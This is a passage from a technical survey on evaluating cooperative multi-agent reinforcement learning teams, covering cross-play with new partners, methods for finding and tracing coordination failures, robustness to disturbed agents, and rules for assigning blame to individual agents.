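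These averages come from four or five training runs per setting. In Yokai, a newer test game, the method closed the gap only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn properly.

In some tasks, an agent can watch its partner instead of relying on a convention. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents on many random layouts of a game much like the aisle, in which two agents must move to different target squares. They did not train the agents with a variety of partners. On a layout the agents had never seen, the agents scored 0.931 with new partners, close to the 0.955 that perfect responses would earn. The result is encouraging, but the game is simple and both agents see everything.

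Nearly all these scores come from partners trained with the same code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by programming Other-Play in 22 slightly different ways and training eight agents with each, using different seeds. They kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. In Yokai, cross-play averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so partners trained from different seeds were a good substitute for partners trained with different code. However, one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams might have differed more in how they interpreted the method.

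Partners that play like people are harder to coordinate with. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained human-like Hanabi players on more than 100,000 two-player games from one website. These players averaged 22.76 with each other. Paired with them, agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, averaged 21.04, compared with 13.91 for Other-Play and 10.16 for ordinary IPPO. Other-Play's median was much higher than its mean, at 19, because it usually cooperated fairly well but sometimes scored zero, which happens when a team makes three mistakes.

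### Do the partners help each other?

A team's score doesn't show which agent did the work, even when one of them has a new partner. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often one Overcooked player's action made a partner's later action possible. They described each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form an "interdependence". This is called constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

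Four leading agents, all trained with varied partners, were tested on two layouts. The two cooks must work together to make soup in Forced Coordination, but either can make it alone in Counter Circuit. With human partners, reward correlated strongly with constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) and weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Two of the agents each earned 120 points in Counter Circuit when playing with copies of themselves, but one pair had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other had 1.8.

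Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable sign of cooperation when the task requires it. This is nearly true by definition in Forced Coordination, where every soup needs three onions and a dish passed across the counter. At 20 points per soup, the published averages with human partners work out to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents, so both measures essentially reflect the number of soups made. The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, but it doesn't mean the agents did badly, since two cooks may do just as well working separately.

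The agents' responses to offers of help are better evidence of a fault. In Counter Circuit, they ignored between 70% and 98% of the handovers that people started. With a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter, two of the four agents earned no reward, although either cook could have made soup alone. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise cooperation. It could also be the problem that Gessler and colleagues observed, where Overcooked agents got stuck when a person left objects on several counters.

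### Interpreting a low score

A cross-play score measures a pair of agents, so a low score may be due to the partner. An evaluator can check this by testing several agents with the same partner, or by training an agent specially for that partner, as Carroll and colleagues did. Human partners make low scores harder to interpret because some don't try to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from their analysis, many because the person was just getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage of training with an imitator over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Whether to include such games depends on whether the agent will encounter people who behave this way.

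The choice of partners can also change how an agent is judged. The right-swerving robot would have had a perfect score if the other three runs had settled on right. The human-like Hanabi players all learned from people who use one family of conventions, so an agent that plays well with them might do worse with people at a board game club. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separates cross-play within one training algorithm from cross-play between algorithms, and evaluators should report which they used. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that agents trained with varied partners often still fail to cooperate reliably with new ones.

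A team that will never change may not need to work well with new partners. The four-player Hanabi teams that scored 0.31 when mixed lose nothing if they stay together, and a fixed team that pulls the 0.9 lever gives up a tenth of its reward for no benefit. But few teams stay fixed for long. If an engineer retrains only one robot in a warehouse, the others have a new partner, even if it looks the same and has the same job. Cross-play between the old and new versions would be a sensible test before the retrained robot goes back to work.

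## Provoking failures with hard starting states and disturbed agents

A well-trained team may fail too rarely for ordinary test episodes to reveal much. If it fails in one episode out of 1,000, an evaluator who runs 100 episodes has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. To see more failures, the evaluator can pick starting states likely to cause them, or deliberately disturb some of the agents. It may still be hard to tell which agent went wrong.

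### Agents that expect different returns

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test teams without disturbing them. Their method is called DisQ, from "disagreeing Q-values". All agents in a cooperative team earn the same reward, so they should estimate similar returns. If one robot estimates a return of 40 points from the current situation and its partner estimates 12, at least one of them is wrong or can't see something important.

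DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value as the return it expects, and adds up the differences between these values over all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|$$

Here oᵢ is what agent i observes in state s. The method then works as follows:

1. Run 25 episodes from random starting states, record D at the start of each, and set a threshold λ that 90% of these values fall below.
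2. Generate a new starting state.
3. Calculate D for it from the agents' Q-values.
4. Run the episode if D is greater than λ. Otherwise, discard the starting state and generate another.

The check takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so discarding a starting state uses very little compute. About 10% of starting states should pass. With only 25 calibration episodes, the share that passed averaged 12.8% and could be as low as 4% or as high as 25%.

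D describes the whole team, but the individual values behind it are more useful for studying one agent. If three robots predict 40, 38 and 12 points, D is 2 + 28 + 26 = 56, and the individual values show that the third robot's prediction is far below the others. The third robot may be faulty, or it may be the only one that can see a blocked aisle, in which case the other two predictions are too high.

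The method needs each agent to estimate the team's return separately, as in IQL. The individual values in VDN and QMIX don't estimate the team's return, so a gap between agents' values could come from the arbitrary way training splits the total.

### Where the gap helped to find failures

Gross and colleagues tried DisQ in four environments: Simple Spread with two to six agents, Speaker-Listener, and two new games. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins under time pressure. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. They trained two teams for each of the eight configurations, one with a shared Q-network and one with separate networks, for a total of 16 teams.

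Gross and colleagues generated starting states either at random or with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm tries 200 starting states, combines the two that led to the lowest returns, and makes small random changes to produce the next 200. With DisQ, a starting state without a gap gets the worst possible score. Each method was limited to 1,000 episodes, and every experiment was repeated 25 times. An episode counted as a failure if its return was as low as roughly the lowest 5% of returns in random tests of the same team.

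DisQ worked best in Speaker-Listener:

| Search method | Failures, shared network | Failures, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) |
| Random with DisQ | 385 of 3,535 (10.9%) | 491 of 4,310 (11.4%) |
| Genetic | 2,012 of 25,000 (8.0%) | 2,691 of 25,000 (10.8%) |
| Genetic with DisQ | 619 of 3,395 (18.2%) | 1,008 of 4,444 (22.7%) |

The rise from 5.0% to 18.2% is the combined effect of DisQ and genetic search. Adding DisQ to either search method roughly doubled the failure rate. It found fewer failures in total because it discarded most starting states, so its main benefit is saving simulation time. Random testing would need about 12,400 episodes to find the 619 failures that genetic search with DisQ found in 3,395.

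The other results are more mixed. Adding DisQ to random search significantly raised the failure rate for 10 of the 16 teams and significantly lowered it for one, the three-agent Simple Spread team with a shared network (from 5.0% to 3.4%). Adding DisQ to genetic search raised the rate for only eight teams, and it cut the rate for the same three-agent team from 20.7% to 5.9%. DisQ made little or no difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, in Coin Collector with separate networks, and in six-agent Simple Spread with a shared network.

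In Knight Wizard Zombies, this is probably because the start of an episode has little effect on the return. The agents' starting positions accounted for 0.4% of the variation in return, compared with 7.0% in two-agent Simple Spread. Most failures in Knight Wizard Zombies also had no large gap at any step. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures began with a gap, 60% developed one later, and 18% never had one. Checking for gaps throughout an episode would therefore catch more failures, and could be useful for monitoring a running team. But it would also raise many false alarms, since 38% of successful episodes had a gap at some point. With a shared network, gaps were about equally common in failed and successful episodes.

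DisQ also depends on good Q-values. When Gross and colleagues tested partly trained Simple Spread teams with a shared network, the starting states DisQ picked were sometimes about half as likely to lead to failure as random ones.

A simpler rule, picking the starting states where the agents predict the lowest returns, might work as well as DisQ. In one of Gross and colleagues' examples, two Simple Spread agents with separate networks made predictions that differed by 9.57 points, and the episode ended in a failure with a return of −107. But both agents had predicted a return of about −95, well below the team's average of about −35 in random tests. An evaluator could have predicted a bad episode from these low predictions without comparing them. Gross and colleagues compared DisQ with random and genetic search, but not with this rule.

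### Poor coordination or one poor agent

DisQ is meant to find coordination failures, in which each agent does what looks best to it but the actions don't fit together. The experiments measured only low returns, which can also result from one agent playing badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they checked how often low returns came with visible signs of poor coordination. In two-agent Simple Spread, agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. With a shared network, the rates were much closer, at 22% and 16%. In Speaker-Listener, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in about 99% of failed episodes, but also in 64% of the others.

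Even a collision doesn't show which agent was at fault, because one may have driven into a partner that was behaving sensibly. When a listener goes to the wrong landmark, the speaker may have sent a bad message or the listener may have misread a good one.

The criterion is also relative to each team, so about 5% of a team's random tests count as failures however good the team is. These failure rates can therefore be used to compare search methods but not teams. Judging whether a team is good enough requires a fixed standard, such as a minimum number of deliveries.

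A starting state that reliably leads to failure is useful for studying individual agents. An evaluator could start several episodes there and replace one robot at a time with its counterpart from another training run. If the team succeeds only when robot C is replaced, C's policy is at least part of the problem. If the team does better whichever robot is replaced, the problem is more likely to be in how the robots' policies work together.

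### Disturbing one agent or all of them

Teams that work well in a simulator may encounter faulty sensors, slipping wheels or unfamiliar conditions once deployed. In the largest such study described here, Li et al. ran 82,620 experiments to test how well cooperative teams cope with these problems. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO that gives every agent its own network) on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotors, traffic and electricity networks. The tasks use simulations of real robots or real-world data.

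The study covers 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affect what agents observe and six affect how they act. In each group, the disturbances can be random, chosen to do the most harm at the current step, or learned to do harm over the whole episode. Each of these three types has two versions, a small disturbance to every agent and a larger one to a single agent. The thirteenth kind changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles.

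Li et al. measured robustness, which is how high a return a team earns while the disturbance continues, and resilience, which is how well it recovers after the disturbance stops. A team can have one without the other. In one task, two quadrotors with disturbed observations reached roughly the right places but couldn't hold their positions. They recovered once their observations were correct again. In another, the quadrotors coped with extra obstacles but overshot the goal when they restarted close to it after the disturbance.

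Li et al.'s most relevant finding for individual agents is that a team that withstands small disturbances to every agent may not withstand a large disturbance to one. Their advice to test both is good, but their claim that the two abilities are uncorrelated is too strong. The statistical test behind it shows only that correlations between single-agent and all-agent disturbances differ from correlations within each group. The test also appears to use 144 correlations, although 12 disturbances form only 66 pairs. If it counted pairs twice, it overstated the evidence, and the result for robustness might not be significant after correction.

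The two versions also differ in the total amount of disturbance. With random actions, for example, the single disturbed agent acts at random in 20% of steps in one version, while every agent does so in 10% of steps in the other. For two quadrotors, both versions produce an average of 0.2 random actions per step. For the largest electricity network, with 38 agents, the average is 0.2 when one agent is disturbed and 3.8 when all are. A team may therefore do better in one test because that test disturbs it less.

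Li et al. report one result for disturbing a single agent, not a separate result for each agent. An evaluator who has to vouch for a particular robot needs to disturb each member in turn and keep the results separate, which takes ten tests instead of one for a team of ten. Averaging the results could hide the worst case, as the average over failures did with the parcel robots.

### Whether good teams are also robust teams

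Teams need to be tested under disturbance because the best teams in ordinary tests are not always the most robust. Li et al. found that teams with higher ordinary returns also tended to do better under mild disturbances and when the environment changed, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more damaging. The weakening trend was strong for both robustness (r = 0.85) and resilience (r = 0.76). These figures appear to describe how steadily the relationship weakens, not the correlation between ordinary returns and robustness.

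Even the correlation under mild disturbances may not help much in choosing a team. Li et al. compared teams trained with 34 settings, some of which worked badly. A team that never learned the task will score poorly with or without a disturbance, and a few such teams can produce a strong correlation. An evaluator usually chooses between teams that have all learned the task, and ordinary returns may be less informative for that choice.

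The training algorithm also mattered, but no algorithm was best overall. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with disturbed observations. Li et al. suggest that MADDPG teams handled disturbed actions better because MADDPG adds random noise to actions throughout training, which gets agents used to actions that don't go as planned.

They also found that robustness can keep changing after the ordinary return has levelled off, much as Abdallah's agents kept changing while their performance stayed flat. Choosing the training checkpoint with the best combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience, instead of the last one, improved robustness by 13.6% on average and ordinary performance by 2.9%. Some improvement was guaranteed because they picked the checkpoint using the same scores, but the larger gain in robustness suggests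 that the last checkpoint is often a poor choice for robustness.

### Training a team to cope with a broken member

If one broken agent makes a team fail, an evaluator may want to train the team to cope. MARTA, a method from *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), does this by making agents malfunction during training. It adds two learners to an ordinary algorithm such as QMIX or VDN. The Switcher decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction and which one. The Adversary controls the malfunctioning agent, which either acts at random or does as much harm as possible. The remaining agents learn to perform as well as they can despite the malfunction.

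The Switcher is rewarded for lowering the team's return but loses a fixed number of points for every malfunction it causes. If this penalty is 2 points, the Switcher gains only from malfunctions that lower the return by more than 2. The penalty prevents constant malfunctions, which tend to make teams overcautious. In Traffic Junction, where agents have to cross intersections without colliding, the Switcher mostly caused malfunctions at intersections, entrances and exits.

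Mguni and colleagues tested teams with malfunctioning agents, using three training runs for each method. These are some of the average returns, with standard deviations:

| Task | Algorithm | Without MARTA | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
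| StarCraft, three marines | QMIX | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 |
| StarCraft, three marines | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | VDN | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |

MARTA improved the average final return in every comparison, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The largest gain, 116.7% for VDN with three marines, comes from three runs, and the standard deviation without MARTA was larger than the mean. Returns in this battle also remained low. An undisturbed MAPPO team in Li et al.'s study earned 18.6 in a battle of the same name, although the two studies may use different reward scales. Malfunctions were also more frequent in some rows than in others, so the gains don't show which algorithm benefits most.

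A version of MARTA that caused malfunctions at random did much worse than one with a trained Switcher, so choosing the right moments seems to matter. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR, an earlier method for coping with harmful teammates. The two did about equally well when the same agent was at risk in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could malfunction during the test.

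These results measure how well the team performs with a malfunctioning member, not how important each member is. The Switcher could also help measure importance. EMAI trains masking agents to find actions that can be randomized without lowering the return, while the Switcher is trained to find the malfunctions that lower it most. An evaluator could freeze a trained team, train only the Switcher and Adversary against it, and see which agents they target. In MARTA, the team keeps learning at the same time, so the Switcher's choices partly reflect weaknesses that the team has since overcome.

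### Finding the agent that failed first

When one agent malfunctions, its teammates may soon behave strangely too. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to identify the agent where the failure began, which they call Patient-0. Their method first looks for the agent whose policy becomes unstable earliest, then checks whether a teammate caused the instability.

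A policy is unstable, in this sense, if a small change in what the agent observes has an unexpectedly large effect on its choice of action. Let a\* be the action that agent i is most likely to take given its observation oᵢ. Shefin and colleagues define a cost that is low when the agent is sure of this action:

$$J_i(o_i)=-\log\pi_i(a^{*}\mid o_i)$$

They then change the observation by a small amount η, keeping a\* the same, and compare the new cost with a straight-line prediction from the old one:

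$$L_i=J_i(o_i+\eta)-\big[J_i(o_i)+\nabla J_i(o_i)^{\top}\eta\big]$$

L is close to zero if the cost changes steadily and larger if it curves sharply. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), where x is a sensor reading. At x = 2 it has a 98% chance of turning left, and raising x by 0.1 gives an L of 0.0003. At x = 0 it is equally likely to turn left or right, and the same change gives an L of 0.0050, about 15 times as large.

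A high L doesn't always mean that something is wrong. The robot in the example may be undecided because both directions are equally good. Shefin and colleagues therefore record each agent's normal range of L in episodes without faults, and flag an agent only when its L goes well beyond that range. The first agent they flag is the initial suspect.

The method can easily flag the wrong agent first. In the experiments, a fault changes the actions an agent carries out, but L depends on what the agent observes. The faulty agent's L may therefore stay normal until its bad actions put it in an unusual position. Meanwhile, a teammate that is very sensitive to its own position may already be unstable. In one five-agent episode of Simple Spread, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7.

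### Tracing the trouble back through the critic

The second stage uses critics that take every agent's action as input, as in MADDPG. Such a critic can estimate how agent i's expected return would change if agent j acted slightly differently. Shefin and colleagues calculate two derivatives of −Qᵢ with respect to agent j's action: the gradient gᵢⱼ, which gives the size and direction of the effect, and the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ, which describes how the effect itself changes. They combine the two as

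$$D_{ij}=g_{ij}^{\top}H_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

If Dᵢⱼ is positive, the harm accelerates as agent j's action gets worse. For example, a small error by j might lower i's score by 1 point, and an error twice as large might lower it by 3. If Dᵢⱼ is negative, the harm grows more slowly as the error increases, so the larger error might lower i's score by only 1.5. The researchers expect trouble to spread mainly where the harm accelerates.

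The traceback then works as follows:

1. Start with the agent that the first stage flagged.
2. For every teammate j, look at the last few steps before the flag. Add up how far j's instability L was from its normal level, counting only steps where Dᵢⱼ is positive and giving recent steps more weight.
3. Move to the teammate with the highest total.
4. Repeat from there, and stop when no teammate has a noticeable total or the search would return to an agent it has already visited.

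In the episode with agent 3, this search traced back from agent 1 to the correct source. The method also draws a graph showing which agents affected which others, how strongly, and how quickly the effects spread.

The published total uses only the sign of Dᵢⱼ, so a teammate with a tiny effect on agent i counts as much as one with a large effect if both were equally unstable. The graph does use the size of the effect, and a traceback that also used it might make fewer mistakes.

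### How often the method finds the right agent

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on Simple Spread and a StarCraft battle between three agents and three enemies. They used MADDPG and HATRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. HATRPO's critic doesn't take actions as input, so they trained another critic on recorded episodes. In each episode, they made one agent take harmful actions and checked whether the method identified it.

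| Task | Algorithm | First flag correct | Wrong first flags corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
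| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The final accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is high, but most of it comes from the first stage. The traceback is less impressive. It corrected about two thirds of the wrong first flags in teams of three and 40% to 49% in teams of five. Someone who knew that the first flag was wrong and guessed among the remaining agents would be right half of the time in a team of three and a quarter of the time in a team of five. The traceback does better than this without that information.

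In the table's row for StarCraft with MADDPG, 16% of first flags were wrong. Correcting 70.8% of them would raise the accuracy to about 95%, but the table reports 88.2%. The correction rate covers only cases in which a downstream agent was flagged first, so other kinds of error may account for some of the gap. The traceback may also have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

Shefin and colleagues also tested whether the critic's derivatives identify the moments when an agent can do the most harm to a teammate. They disturbed the same agent in the same way at two moments in an episode: a "critical" one, when its effect on the teammate was strong and accelerating, and a "robust" one, when its effect was weak and not accelerating. They compared the two disturbances by how long the instability lasted and how far reward and Q-values fell. The table shows how often the disturbance at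 the critical moment had the greater effect; 50% is chance level.

| Task | Algorithm | Instability | Reward | Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
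| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

The instability measure did best in all six settings, but it led both other measures by at least 20 percentage points in only two of them. Shefin and colleagues conclude that it reveals weaknesses that reward and Q-values don't. Another reading is that the "critical" moments often weren't critical for the team. With MADDPG, a disturbance at these moments made the policies unstable for longer but lowered the reward no more often than one at the other moments. An evaluator who cares about deliveries might reasonably ignore instability that doesn't affect them. The near-chance results for Q-values are surprising, because the researchers chose the critical moments for their large estimated effect on those values.

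### What the tracing experiments leave open

Shefin and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other way of finding the source of unusual behaviour. They explain that earlier methods detect such behaviour without identifying the agent that started it. But an evaluator could use one of those detectors as a baseline by treating the first agent it flags as the source.

An even simpler method would be to compare each recorded action with the policy's usual choice. The first stage already requires the agents' policies, and the simulated fault made an agent take actions that its own policy would normally avoid, so this comparison should expose the faulty agent almost immediately, without any derivatives. It would fail if a broken sensor produced false observations and the agent responded normally to them, or if the policy itself had learned something harmful. Tracing through the critic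 would be most valuable in those cases, but the experiments didn't include them.

The method also needs critics with usable derivatives. StarCraft actions are discrete choices, such as moving or attacking, so the researchers had to approximate them with continuous values. They suspect this made the signals less reliable for MADDPG. Critics are also learned estimates, so they may be wrong in the unusual situations that follow a fault. Calculating second derivatives for every pair of agents takes extra time, which could be a problem for large teams.

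The assumption that each failure has a single source is probably the most restrictive. Two robots might break down together, but the traceback would still follow a single chain of agents. Many coordination failures have no faulty agent. When two robots meet in an aisle and swerve to the same side, both may be following their policies exactly, so looking for the one that deviated first won't explain the collision. Even when one agent clearly deviated first, deciding whether it is to blame requires comparing what happened with what it and its teammates could have done instead.

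## Assigning responsibility for a particular failure

Agents' average contributions can't show which of them caused a particular failure, because one bad episode barely changes an average over a thousand. We have to go back to that episode and ask what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently.

### Replaying an episode with one decision changed

A counterfactual replay changes one decision and keeps the episode's original chance events, so that any difference in the outcome comes from that decision.

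A Dec-POMDP doesn't contain enough information for this. It gives the probability of each next state, but not which state would have followed a different action in this particular episode. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add what is missing by rewriting it as a structural causal model. In such a model, every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term that stands for chance. For example, the next state is

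$$S_t=g(S_{t-1},\mathbf{a}_{t-1},U_t)$$

Observations and the agents' choices have similar equations. A replay then takes three steps:

1. Work out the noise values that produced the recorded episode.
2. Replace one agent's action at one step.
3. Recalculate everything that follows with the same noise values, letting all the agents respond according to their policies.

Reusing the simulator's random seed, as Ruggeri and colleagues did, does not always keep the chance events the same. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, so if the changed action makes the program draw one more or one fewer number, every later chance event may change. Giving each chance event its own random number avoids this.

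### Blame as avoidable loss

Before turning to single outcomes, the same researchers studied how to divide blame for a team's poor average return. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the shortfall Δ as the return of the best possible joint policy minus the team's actual return. The loss that a group S could have avoided is

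$$\Delta_S=J(\pi_S^{*},\pi_{-S})-J(\pi)$$

where π\*_S is the best the group could do while everyone else keeps their current policies. This compares agents with their best possible behaviour instead of a no-op. A robot that makes most of the deliveries can therefore still receive blame if it could have made more.

They list properties that we might want from a rule for dividing blame. Three are Shapley's axioms applied to avoidable loss: efficiency (the total blame equals the shortfall), symmetry, and invariance, which is their name for the null-player property. Other properties include:

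- Validity: the total blame is no greater than the shortfall.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the loss it could have avoided.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return, with the other policies fixed.

No rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the team earns:

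| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both choose 0, the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have avoided all of it by choosing 2, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1 point of blame. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve anything, so it gets no blame. Agent 1 gets all 1.1, which is more than before, even though its new choice helped the team.

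The Shapley value gives these results. An engineer who adjusted agent 1 to reduce its Shapley blame would move it from 1 back to 0, and the team would earn nothing.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four alternatives. Marginal contribution blames each agent for the loss it could have avoided alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as the rationality property allows. The Banzhaf index is like the Shapley value but weights all coalitions equally. Their own proposal, average participation, splits each group's avoidable loss equally among the members whose improvement could ever help, then averages over all groups. In the game above, agent 1's blame under average participation falls from 1 to 0.73 when agent 1 improves.

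| Rule | Valid | Efficient | Symmetric | Performance-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker form | Yes | Weaker form |

### How the blame rules behaved in experiments

In one experiment, two agents shared control of a vehicle on a grid. The first steered, and the second could override it, with a small penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its actions using a model of the first, and the experiment varied that model's accuracy. The second agent acted best when the model was correct, so its blame should have been lowest then. It was lowest under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

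The other experiment tested failures that no agent could fix alone. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path. The team gained a point whenever the agents on the lower path had enough combined weight, and otherwise lost one. All four always took the upper path. The published set-up implies these totals of blame, as multiples of the shortfall:

| Weight needed (fewest agents) | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Shapley value | Average participation |
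|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (two) | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 (three) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 (four) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

When preventing a failure required at least two agents to act differently, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to anyone, which makes them useless for many coordination failures. The Shapley value seems the better choice for these cases, despite its perverse incentive.

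Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered evaluators who have only estimates of the agents' policies. Applying the Shapley value to estimated policies usually gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew as the estimates got worse. Another method gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with any plausible set of policies. It never gives an agent too much blame, but it leaves more of the shortfall unexplained and is slower, taking about 92 seconds instead of two on the four-agent task.

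### What counts as a cause

All of these rules divide a loss in average return, while the 2022 paper is about which actions caused one particular outcome. The usual starting point in both law and philosophy is the "but-for" test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A set of actions can also pass the test together, if no smaller part of the set passes it.

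The but-for test gives odd answers when agents react to events. In one of the paper's examples, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and uses the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing only the first poisoning would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have used the second chance. Under the test, the cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first chance together with not poisoning it at the second.

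The most influential alternative, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, lets us keep some actions as they actually were during the replay. This solves the first example but fails in another, where a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin always picks the other drink. But if we keep the poison in the wine and put the antidote there too, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death.

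Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both cases:

1. Find a set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome, such that no smaller part of the set would have been enough.
2. Replay the episode with those changes.
3. For each changed action, check whether the agent had the same information in the replay as in the original episode. If it did, the original action is part of the cause. If not, the changed action is a "contingency", a condition of the replay that doesn't count as a cause.

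In the first example, only the first poisoning is a cause, and the missing second poisoning is a contingency. In the second example, only the assassin's action is a cause.

The next step is to turn causes into degrees of responsibility. An existing method, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, gives an agent m/k, where k is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and m is how many actions in the cause are the agent's own. If an agent takes part in several causes, its highest score counts. By this method, the assassin with two chances has a responsibility of 1/2, but would have had 1 without the plan to try again. The 2022 method removes this advantage and takes all the causes into account:

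$$\rho_i=\frac{\sum_c b_c\,\dfrac{m_c}{k_c-w_c}}{\sum_c b_c}$$

The sum runs over every combination c of a cause, the changed actions and a contingency. Here w_c is the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency, and b_c is a weight that the evaluator chooses. The assassin now gets a score of 1 with or without the plan. The agents' scores don't have to add up to 1.

### Two robots that make the same mistake

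Suppose robots A and B each have to fasten one strap on a load. They act at the same moment, and the load falls if either strap is loose. In one episode both robots leave their straps loose, and the load falls. Either mistake alone would have made it fall.

If we correct only A's mistake, the load still falls because of B's, and vice versa. If we correct both, the load stays on, so the smallest sufficient set contains both actions. Neither robot has different information in the replay, so both mistakes are part of the cause, and each robot has a responsibility of 1/2.

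If the load is worth 1 point and the robots always behave this way, we can apply the rules for dividing blame. The Shapley value also gives each robot 1/2, average participation gives each 1/6, and marginal contribution gives each 0.

The result can change if B acts just after A and can see A's strap. If B leaves its own strap loose only when A's is loose, correcting A's mistake would have been enough to prevent the failure, so A has a responsibility of 1 and B has 0. This seems reasonable, at least as an account of what made the difference. But if B would leave its strap loose whatever A did, both actions have to change, and correcting A's strap also changes what B sees. Under the 2022 definition, B's action then becomes a contingency, so A has a responsibility of 1/2 and B has 0, even though B's mistake was just as bad.

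An evaluator could fix this by leaving A's strap out of B's information, since the definition concerns only the information an agent uses to decide. But it is hard to tell which information a neural network uses. If the network has memory, almost any earlier change would alter that memory, so a later mistake could rarely share a cause with an earlier one.

### Nineteen explanations for one draw

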